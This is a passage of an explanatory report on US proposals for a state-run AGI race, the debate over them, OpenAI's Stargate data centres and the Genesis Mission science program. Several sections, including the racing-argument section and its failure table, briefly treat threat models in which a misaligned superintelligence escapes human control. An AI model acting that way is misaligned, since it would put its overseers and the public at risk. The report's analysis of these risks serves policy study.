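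He also doubted the analogy. The military uses of AI that the commission described, such as autonomous drones and better target recognition, did not obviously depend on the large general-purpose models that a race to AGI would produce. AGI might turn out to resemble electricity, which every modern army needs but nobody would develop through a secret crash program. He suspected that the next generation of models would disappoint and that $100 billion data centres might prove unnecessary. That suspicion has held up poorly, since companies went on to spend on that scale themselves. Their spending also makes it harder to answer his question about what the government would add.

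Kuiken came close to addressing the question of evidence in an interview with Axios in February 2025, shortly after DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had surprised many Americans with the quality of its models. He said he had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence services to announce that it was further ahead than anyone had thought. This is an argument for insurance, which makes sense if the program is cheap or the danger is very large. But it would justify a race whatever China was doing, and it leaves out the possibility that an American race might cause a Chinese one, which is the central worry of those who oppose racing on strategic grounds.

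In the same interview, Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, drew a different lesson from DeepSeek, the first Chinese surprise after the report. He linked it to export controls rather than the proposed Manhattan Project, calling the timing "really quite helpful" because the administration was considering tighter controls.

### Safety provisions

The commission attached no safety provisions to the AGI program. None of its 32 recommendations requires tests before a model's release, security standards for the labs, an inspector or a plan for an AI system that escapes control. The commission did ask for safeguards in other areas, including stronger powers to recall dangerous Chinese consumer goods and rules for commercial spaceflight that would keep "safety as a top priority". The closest it came to an AI safeguard was a proposed ban on board seats and inside information for China-based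 investors in strategic technology companies. The ban might reduce leaks, but it would apply whether or not the AGI program existed.

Axios asked Kuiken about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. He replied that he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government, which does not answer whether any country could control it. He acknowledged "risks along the way" and said people would have to confront them. Asked about regulation, Schriver said the administration was not "completely allergic" to it and that complacency about China would worry him more.

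The commission's two-paragraph recommendation included a DX rating, a detailed instrument for speeding up the program, but nothing to make the program safer. A recommendation that short did not have to contain a complete safety regime, and Congress could have added conditions later, such as requiring companies that received contracts to meet security standards.

### What became of the recommendation

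Congress did not create the program. In early 2025, while commissioners were still presenting the report to lawmakers, Congress was busy with a large budget bill. By November 2026 the politics had become much less favourable. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, and voters had passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm expected bills on data centres, frontier model safety, cybersecurity and worker welfare. It noted bipartisan support for ideas ranging from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence.

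In 2024 Helberg had also suggested a more modest step, easier permits for data centres, as an example of how government and industry could work together. Permitting changes were still advancing on 9 November 2026, when the Senate voted 73 to 25 to move forward with a bill that would change federal permitting, although it would also protect electricity customers from the costs that data centres create.

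The commission seems to have quickly turned to other priorities. USCC's *2025 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* (2025) begins with a call for a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions. The commission also asked for another big technology initiative that year, chiefly for quantum technology, which uses the physics of very small particles for computing and communication. In Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), AI now appears in parentheses, in the line "Whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)".

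The 2026 report, published on 18 November, has one chapter on China's AI industry and another on its use of data. Schriver now chairs the commission and Kuiken is vice chair, so the man who proposed the AGI program has more influence there than he had in 2024. But his emphasis has changed. In August 2026 he called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a Chinese account of his comments to Reuters.

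Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarizes the commission's 30 new recommendations and does not mention the AGI program. The commission has very probably dropped the idea, since even a short news article would be unlikely to leave out a renewed call for a Manhattan Project. It still sees the United States as ahead. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports the commission's finding that China remains well behind in computing power, mainly because of US export restrictions.

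Two of the new proposals address some of the same issues by other means. The commission wants companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales will not take manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. This rule would put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones without a state program, whereas a DX rating would have put the US government ahead of every other buyer. The 2024 plan did not include independent security assessments of AI models, but the commission now recommends them for Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, when Americans use those models for sensitive purposes such as running critical infrastructure.

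## The argument that a state race to AGI would defeat itself

Some of the commission's opponents accept its view of the stakes but reject its conclusion. If superintelligence would let one country dominate all the others, they argue, then openly trying to build it first is one of the most dangerous things a government could do. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) made this case a month after the commission's report, citing both the report and Aschenbrenner's essays. Corin Katzke works at Convergence Analysis, a research group, and Gideon Futerman at the University of Oxford. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that rival states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Both papers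 were responses to an idea that was gaining influence in Washington, not to an accident or attack.

### The Manhattan Trap

The argument for racing rests on two premises. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. That would require a leap in ability that comes too fast for other states to catch up and that defeats their nuclear deterrents, for example by locating every missile submarine. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either premise, but they argue that anyone who accepts both has good reason not to race.

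Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that a US project is a year away from a system that would make China's nuclear arsenal useless. If China waits, it will be at the mercy of the United States. If it attacks American data centres and chip factories with cyber or conventional weapons, it risks a war, but might hope to keep it limited. On the two premises, attacking could look like the safer choice. The United States could avoid this danger if China did not grasp what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no rival to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but its construction, power use and supply chains would reveal it. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, in which case the race would be so close that neither side could slow down for safety without risking defeat.

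If Chinese spies can steal the model, the American lead disappears, but security good enough to stop them leaves China with one less alternative to an attack.

The next danger is losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that if AGI would give a state a decisive advantage, losing control of it would be both worse and more likely. Losing control of a system able to overpower the armies of great powers would be catastrophic, and a very sudden leap in ability would leave developers little time to find out whether their methods of control still worked. The claim about severity follows directly from the premise of decisive advantage, but the claim about likelihood is less secure because it depends on how hard such systems are to control.

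The last danger is that the system would make a coup at home much easier. Whoever controlled it, perhaps a project director or a few officials, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies. Because a race demands speed and secrecy, Congress and the public would have little chance to object.

Gibbons likens the power held by the heads of frontier labs to the US president's power to order a nuclear launch alone, which makes most Americans uneasy, according to polls. A centralised project would move the lab heads' decisions to the president, who answers to voters but is still one person. Gibbons also sees a limit to the comparison, because a nuclear weapon kills when a leader launches it, whereas a released AI model does harm later, when large numbers of people misuse it. The Manhattan Project never had to decide whether to offer its product to the public,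 so it is a poor guide to one of the main decisions an AI project would face.

According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the political scientist James Fearon thinks nuclear states could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, China would have less reason to attack a US project, but the United States would also have less reason to start one.

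### Why restraint might be rational

Supporters of a race often reply that it is unavoidable. They have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate it with payoffs. If both states hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but then racing would never pay and there would be no dilemma.)

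Suppose the rival holds back with probability *p*. With these numbers, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is greater than 1/9. A government would therefore need to be only about 11% confident that its rival was complying with an agreement, and inspections could be far from perfect.

The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for winning alone. A government that was confident of controlling superintelligence and wanted to dominate the world might value that outcome at 12. It would then race even if it were sure that its rival would not, which would restore the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman exclude this case by assuming that states mainly want to survive. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that survival would satisfy either power,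 since China wants to match or surpass the United States and some Americans want to use AI to defend Western values against China.

Fear can also start a race between states that want only to survive. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. So the United States goes ahead. To change that decision, a treaty would have to lower the 20% chance that China builds one.

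They propose to do this through verification. Satellites can spot very large data centres, and auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices on chips could supply further evidence. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which would let inspectors check it without learning much about the rest of a country's economy or armed forces. This expectation is probably the weakest part of the proposal, because frontier labs train their most capable models for sale to ordinary customers, so the same data centre could serve a business and a race. The authors concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute.

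### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which does not rely on trust. Under MAIM, a state that makes an open bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attacker can expect to be destroyed in return.

The process starts with espionage, because a state has to know what its rival is building. If it sees a threat, it can first try covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. The next step is an open cyberattack on the project's data centres, followed by physical strikes on them. As a last resort, the state can threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. The steps get more severe so that the rival has several chances to back down. MAIM would need little new money or law at the lower steps, since intelligence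 agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare attacks on their computers.

The proposal also includes measures to make the standoff less dangerous. States would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and would tell each other which kinds of project they would not tolerate. Over time, inspections would replace some of the spying.

Critics doubt that states could observe rival AI projects well enough for deterrence to work. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, points out that chips and data centres are incomplete measures of progress. DeepSeek's surprise success in January 2025 owed much to better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect. Spies would have to watch a dozen or more labs, and a breakthrough might come too quickly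 for them to report it. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack it needlessly, or it might miss a project that was a real threat. Either mistake could be disastrous. The spying itself could also raise tensions, since an agent who can monitor a project can often steal from it.

The red lines are another difficulty. Hendrycks's main example is fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human help. MIRI objects that labs will approach this point gradually, so there may never be a day when a rival can say a lab has crossed the line. The objection has become more relevant since 2025. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages of this automation may already be visible, because coding agents do so much of the engineering at AI companies.

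Even a well-timed attack might only delay the project. According to MIRI, developers could restore a corrupted model from an earlier copy, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges within its reach. In the war games the essay describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other and both kept going. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, similarly objected that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to give up its project, because it would lose about as much by giving up as by being sabotaged.

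Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote that objection and answer that deterrence can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. It can force the rival to spend money on defences and push it towards less risky methods. They say most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They also argue that red lines can be vague. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has brought the grid down.

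The grid example is less helpful than it seems, because everyone would notice a blackout, but a lab could automate its research without any outward sign. Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a good answer to people who want to race, but it does not show that threats of sabotage are better than a treaty.

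### Seven ways a national project could fail

Barnett and Scher list seven ways in which a US national project could fail.

| Failure | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| The US lead is too small | China overtakes the United States |
| Dangerous capabilities spread | Terrorists or hostile states use advanced AI, for instance to make biological weapons |
| War | Russia threatens nuclear war, or US and Chinese sabotage escalates |
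| Technical limits | The project needs more compute than the country has, or current methods stop improving |
| Misalignment | Developers fail to give the AI the goals they intended, perhaps because they rushed, and humans lose control |
| No decisive advantage | Nuclear deterrence survives, or rivals block the new weapons |
| Failure of government | Somebody uses the AI to seize power, or fear of such abuse stops officials from using it at all |

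The project would have to avoid all seven failures to achieve its aims. If it had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each one, it would have about a 48% chance of avoiding them all. The real chances are unknown and certainly not independent. If current methods stopped improving, for example, the project would disappoint its sponsors but be much less likely to produce an AI that nobody could control. Several of the failures would be expensive disappointments, so the list does not show that a national project would probably end in catastrophe.

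The argument shows how much more a national project would have to achieve than Apollo, which succeeded once the astronauts got home. An AI project would also have to turn technical success into lasting security without provoking a war or a coup. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of war and of lasting authoritarian rule high under a national project and moderate if governments leave private labs largely alone. They also argue that a government that had merged the labs would have fewer developers to stop if it decided the work was too dangerous, an advantage that supporters of a race rarely mention.

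### Is China racing?

These arguments would matter less if China were already running a secret crash program. Kuiken asked his fellow commissioners to allow for that kind of surprise, but the public evidence in 2026 points to a different strategy. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and warn that the United States could provoke the race it fears.

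The most detailed recent evidence comes from critics of Beijing. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a seven-month investigation into Chinese AI models. They found that leading Chinese developers were making heavy losses and surviving with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. The State Council, China's cabinet, had called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committees say the resulting strategy is to sell models cheaply, or give them away, until foreign customers depend on them.

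This is a large program of subsidies and part-ownership, but it is not a centralised project. None of the committees' five main findings is that Beijing has started a project to build AGI. A government that expected decisive military power from its best models would also have little reason to let anyone download them. That inference is limited, because the committees have a classified annex and cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Doing so would strengthen the case that China is racing.

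China can compete closely without such a project. The committees cite an American developer's September 2026 finding that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, a US model that had been judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. The committees say that much of China's apparent progress came from American models, and that Chinese companies used fake accounts to collect the models' answers in bulk and reproduce their abilities. If that is correct, a faster American program could also speed up Chinese AI.

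### The reply that someone will build it anyway

The strongest argument for a state project holds even if China is not racing today. Companies are already trying to build AGI, and foreign rivals will follow them. If the government stays out, the work will continue at private firms with weaker security than a state could impose. Aschenbrenner wanted a guarded site partly for this reason. Hendrycks and Khoja, who oppose racing, agree that security is weak and call it "remarkably lax" at most labs. *The Manhattan Trap* compares a race with mutual restraint, but a president cannot simply choose mutual restraint when there is no treaty and several companies are competing at home.

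This is a good reason for the state to protect the labs' models but a weaker reason to build AGI sooner, because a government could require better security without setting a goal or deadline for AGI. Guarded buildings would also not stop foreign companies from copying a model by querying it through fake accounts. To prevent that, the project would have to check customers much more strictly or stop selling its best models, and it would lose some of the revenue that now pays for them.

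Better protection can also make an attack more likely. Barnett and Scher explain that deterrence by sabotage needs security strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival states to see in and interfere. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that if projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Inspections could reassure a rival without leaving projects open to sabotage. But according to research cited by Katzke and Futerman, states rarely agree to arms control, largely because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to threaten a country's security.

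## Stargate, a private project announced at the White House

Stargate is a private venture to build data centres for OpenAI. President Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office and two months after the USCC asked Congress for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Its stated budget is $500 billion over four years, an average of $125 billion a year. Berg and Ho give almost exactly the same figure as the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak annual spending. But the federal government neither started nor funded Stargate, so it is not a national AI megaproject.

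### The announcement

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a joint statement with the Japanese investment group SoftBank, describes a new company that would build AI infrastructure in the United States and start deploying $100 billion "immediately". Its first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and MGX, an investment firm owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. No other government was among the named funders. SoftBank took charge of finances and OpenAI took charge of operations. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, became chairman. Microsoft and the chip designers Nvidia and Arm joined as technology partners.

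Trump appeared with Son, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Larry Ellison of Oracle. Fortune (2025) reported that Trump predicted 100,000 new jobs and promised executive orders to secure enough energy for the data centres. According to Scientific American, he also said that he would help "a lot" through emergency declarations, and that he wanted to keep AI infrastructure in the country because "China is a competitor".

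The three executives said Trump had made the project possible, but PBS pointed out that it dated from 2024 and that construction had already started. Crews began clearing land for the first site, in Abilene, Texas, in May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. OpenAI wanted more computing power to train models and serve customers, and rivalry with China let the partners present a commercial construction plan as a "strategic capability" for national security. In John Kingdon's terms, they had a finished proposal and found a political opening for it without a crisis.

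Elon Musk, who runs a competing lab, said at once that the partners didn't have the money, which Altman denied. The Information reported that SoftBank and OpenAI had each committed $19 billion and that Oracle and MGX would each put in $7 billion. That comes to $52 billion, about half of what the partners said they would deploy immediately. Loans and other investors were to supply the rest.

### What the state supplied

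The federal government mostly offered faster approvals. On 20 January, Trump had declared a national energy emergency and told agencies to use emergency procedures to approve power projects. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Hosts Tech Titans at Press Conference Linking Energy and AI* (2025) reports that he linked his energy orders to AI at the press conference. In July 2025 he signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centres and the power plants that serve them. The order also directed the Commerce Department to offer qualifying projects financial support, which could include loans and tax incentives. Any company with a large enough project could benefit, including OpenAI's competitors.

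Electricity was the main bottleneck. In Northern Virginia, the wait for a grid connection had grown from two years to as much as seven, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, so several Stargate developers decided to build their own power plants. State officials issue many of the permits. In November 2026 Texas approved 620 gas engines totalling 2,582 megawatts (MW) for a campus in Shackelford County. The previous permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs, Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reports. The state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on pausing all data-centre permits, though she says she cannot stop projects that already have permits. Stargate also received an 85% tax abatement from Abilene's city council, according to a KUT News report quoted in Off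 the Kuff's *Data centers and the local housing market*.

The federal role is larger in Pike County, Ohio, where Washington provided the land and negotiated a trade agreement that brought in foreign capital. The site is a former plant where the government enriched uranium for nuclear weapons during the Cold War. According to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*, it was one of 16 federal sites that the Energy Department listed in 2025 as possible locations for data centres. The department is leasing land there for a campus that SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy will build. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) says that $33.3 billion for gas-fired power will come from Japan under the trade agreement, and that SB Energy is investing $4.2 billion in transmission lines. In August 2026 OpenAI took a 20-year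 lease on about 8 gigawatts (GW) of computing capacity at the site. OpenAI (2026) does not call the campus part of Stargate, but the main partners are the same.

In February 2026 the Energy Department closed a $26.5 billion federal loan package for power companies in Georgia and Alabama, two states that have no Stargate site. The department's *Powering America's AI Future* lists the package among its measures for AI.

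Diplomacy mattered most for Stargate's projects abroad. In May 2025, during Trump's tour of the Gulf, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a giant AI campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and its partners then announced Stargate UAE as part of that campus. Nvidia needs an American export licence to ship its best chips there, so the US government could have blocked the project by not issuing one. In Argentina, OpenAI signed a letter of intent for a data centre costing up to $25 billion, but by May 2026 the economy ministry had not received an application for the available investment incentives.

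### Why the Manhattan Project comparison fails

The comparison was easy to make because the president had announced a vast technical project, named a foreign rival and stood beside people who said they were building AGI. Newspapers on both sides of the Atlantic made it within days.

The two projects differ most obviously in ownership. The US government owned the wartime bomb factories, though contractors ran them. Nover calls Stargate "a privately funded joint venture" in *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley*. At Abilene, a company called Crusoe constructed the buildings, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them.

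Stargate also lacks the Manhattan Project's secrecy. Anyone can follow the construction through satellite images and regulatory filings. Epoch AI's researchers use the number of cars parked outside a building as a clue to whether it has opened. OpenAI does guard the models inside, but as trade secrets rather than state secrets.

Stargate's data centres train new models and also run ChatGPT for paying users, so they have to earn money, and no single achievement will complete the work. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, had one purpose and one customer. Stargate also serves only OpenAI, whereas a centralised project would have merged its data centres with the similarly sized sites that competitors are building.

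In 2026, OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the Abilene data center to 2.1 GW. "We considered expanding it further", an OpenAI executive wrote, but the company preferred to put the capacity elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe on the 900 MW site next door. The companies could settle this among themselves because no federal official has the authority over Stargate that Groves had over the Manhattan Project.

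### What the partners had built and financed by late 2026

In July 2025 OpenAI restated the goal as $500 billion for 10 GW of capacity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven US sites in April 2026 with more than 9 GW planned in total, not far below New York City's peak demand. These figures cover all the power a site can draw, including cooling, so they are higher than the power available to the computers alone, known as IT power.

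| Site | Planned total capacity | Latest reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | An estimated 824 MW of IT power by 1 November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2 GW | First Nvidia racks due within weeks, as of 20 November 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Under construction, with a warning of delay in October 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Under construction, nothing running in July 2026 |
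| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundation work in April 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundation work in April 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared by April 2026 |

Epoch AI estimates that Abilene's IT power grew from 103 MW in September 2025 to 206 MW that December and 412 MW in May 2026. Oracle said on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered 618 MW, or six of the eight buildings. The estimate of 824 MW assumes that the last two had opened by 1 November, which may be slightly early, since Oracle called the campus "nearly complete" on 20 November. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model at Abilene. In late November Epoch AI ranked the campus third among the world's AI data centres by IT power, behind a SpaceXAI site in Memphis and one that Amazon runs for Anthropic.

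Abilene's estimated capital cost is $31.2 billion, about 6% of the $500 billion, and nearly half of the four years have passed. At the end of 2025, the estimate for its working buildings was $7.8 billion. Neither number includes work on unfinished sites, so total spending is certainly higher. Still, there is little sign that the partners deployed $100 billion immediately. Epoch AI thought in April that there was enough time to finish by 2029.

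Most of the money does not come from a common Stargate fund. LongPort's *A year after the White House press conference*, an item on an investors' website, reports that OpenAI found it expensive to finance its own sites and could save money if a company with better credit, such as Oracle, signed the lease and passed the capacity on. OpenAI has since agreed to buy $300 billion of cloud services from Oracle over five years. Oracle has to build the capacity first, which worried its investors. In CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*, the company says it closed its funding gap in November 2026 by raising about $10 billion in stock and $10 billion in debt. Infobae's *Oracle asegura que tiene fondos para cumplir su contrato* (2026) adds that the plan draws on credit from suppliers. Even if Oracle is right about the funding, it will recover the money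 only if OpenAI uses the capacity and pays for it.

Kiến Thức's *Siêu dự án AI Stargate 500 tỷ USD mắc kẹt*, a Vietnamese summary of other media reports, says that in October 2026 Oracle sent the developers of Stargate's New Mexico project a force majeure notice, a formal warning that events outside its control might prevent it from meeting the contract. Oracle cited problems with power and permits. Investors were reportedly already trading an $18 billion loan for the project at a discount.

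### The dispute over a federal backstop

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI seemed to ask the government to share this financial risk. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private equity and a federal "backstop" would help finance its chips. Under such a guarantee, the government repays the lender if the borrower cannot, so the lender charges less interest and taxpayers carry the risk of a default.

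Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, ruled out any federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier model companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He acknowledged discussing guarantees for US chip factories, which he considered a different matter.

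In a letter to the White House on 27 October, OpenAI had asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres and servers, and to offer grants, loans or loan guarantees to industrial suppliers. Altman's denial was therefore accurate about guarantees for data centres, but OpenAI did want a large public subsidy for them.

Sacks's argument depends on competition. A government can let one lab fail if four others remain, but it could hardly let a centralised project fail after merging the labs into it. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen released that week, Altman had already suggested that the government might end up as AI's insurer of last resort simply because the industry would be so large.

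Nvidia later provided a private backstop for the campus in Ohio. According to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026), Nvidia will reportedly cover up to $105 billion of the shortfall if OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy has to sell the site at a loss. Nvidia has an interest in the project because the campus will use only its hardware. The arrangement spares taxpayers for now, but it also means a failure at OpenAI could hurt the country's most important chip designer, which might make Sacks's promise harder for a later administration to keep.

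### Safety provisions

The Stargate announcement contained no safety provisions. OpenAI and SoftBank wrote that AGI should benefit all of humanity, but set no security standard for the data centres and no tests for the models trained in them. The partners' later promises for Ohio concern electricity bills, water, jobs and community grants. OpenAI will publish an annual report on the campus, covering local hiring, community investment, and water and energy use.

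The Energy Department's announcement of the Ohio partnership covers energy prices, jobs and cleaning up the old uranium plant, but includes no terms on AI safety. For another of its sites, Savannah River in South Carolina, the department said any lease would depend on "safety and security evaluations", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Private-sector data center plans advance for Paducah and Savannah River sites*. That site houses nuclear facilities, so the phrase probably refers to them rather than to the behaviour of AI models.

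The government had briefly planned to ask for more from AI companies. On 14 January 2025, a week before the Stargate announcement, President Biden ordered the defence and energy departments to lease federal land for AI data centres. His order attached conditions to the leases, including security measures and work with the government to evaluate the national security risks of models developed on the sites. Trump's permitting order of July 2025 revoked Biden's order. The Trump administration kept the idea of leasing federal land to AI companies, which led to the Ohio campus, but dropped those conditions.

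## The Genesis Mission, a federal program for AI in science

The Genesis Mission is a US government program to speed up scientific research with AI. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025, ten months after he announced Stargate. The order called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The comparison has some historical basis, since the Department of Energy, which runs the program, traces its national laboratories back to the wartime project. However, the program's funding is not yet on a comparable scale.

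### What the order requires

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), centers on a computing system called the American Science and Security Platform. The Department of Energy must use it to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud computing, federal scientific data and AI models. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the result as a "closed-loop" system for experiments. For instance, a team looking for a new battery material could use a model trained on decades of federal data to suggest candidates. A robotic laboratory would make and test them, and the results would be fed back into the model to improve its next suggestions. AI agents would handle much of the work between these steps.

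The energy secretary, Chris Wright, is responsible for carrying out the order, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, leads the program overall and coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former IBM research executive, runs the program day to day.

The order set these deadlines:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 60 days (23 January 2026) | List at least 20 scientific and technological challenges for the program to address |
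| 90 days (22 February) | Identify the computing, storage and networks available |
| 120 days (24 March) | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 days (22 July) | Review laboratories where AI could direct robotic experiments |
| 270 days (21 August) | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| One year (24 November), then annually | Report to the president |

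The department only had to "seek to demonstrate" a first version of the platform within 270 days, and only if it had the money. By November 2026 it had unveiled the platform, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The program's aims had also grown to include doubling the productivity of American research within a decade, though researchers would struggle to agree on how to measure that productivity.

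### Why Trump launched it in 2025

No disaster prompted the Genesis Mission. The order's opening lines refer to a "race for global technology dominance" in AI. *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites China's scientific progress as a reason for the program's ambition. China is keeping up with the United States in scientific publications, research facilities and AI tools for discovery, and is ahead in some areas. This rivalry had been building for years, so it explains the program's purpose better than its timing.

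Congress had already taken a small step in the same direction. Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-organization* (2025) traces the program's legal basis to a section of that year's large budget law, which provided $150 million for national laboratories and companies to work together on AI models. The administration had a modest program it could enlarge and a president who wanted to lead the world in AI, but no event like Gagarin's flight to help it get money from Congress.

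### Federal money

The order provided no funds. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million for scientific AI projects, most of it for the national laboratories, as Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*. In March 2026 it opened a competition with about $293 million available, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*.

The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 applications, Wright said, according to E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*. On 22 July the department chose 278 of them. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest project is due to receive $60 million over three years. Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent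 in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) identifies it as Prometheus, an effort led by Idaho National Laboratory to halve nuclear reactors' development time and operating costs. Selection did not guarantee funding, because the department still had to negotiate terms with each team and reserved the right to drop any of them.

The Department of Energy announced another 12 awards, worth $159 million, on 8 October, along with six smaller first-phase projects. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the first year's total as 297 projects, although the two announcements add up to 296. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" loosely in that title, since the projects include software for mapping geothermal reservoirs and for designing chips that can withstand radiation.

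The Department of Energy wanted much more for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. Its formal request to Congress, *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum*, asked for $1.2 billion for a new office to run the program. Both chambers rejected the request. House appropriators said they supported the Genesis Mission but wanted more detail on its costs and infrastructure, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). A Senate draft in November offered up to about $467.8 million, spread across three offices. Congress had still not settled the matter by 24 November, and the department was running on stopgap funding due to expire on 11 December. Gil told FedScoop that the program was "limited by funding".

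Some of the resistance concerns the rest of the science budget. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* shows that the administration requested $8.38 billion for all of Gil's offices together, an increase of only $116 million. A new office costing $1.2 billion would therefore leave about $1.1 billion less for the others, though part of that difference could be existing work moved to the new office. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil denies reports that he is diverting research funds to the program. In Tech Policy Press's *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, says the program should not replace the work of other research agencies.

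### Pledges from agencies, companies and Japan

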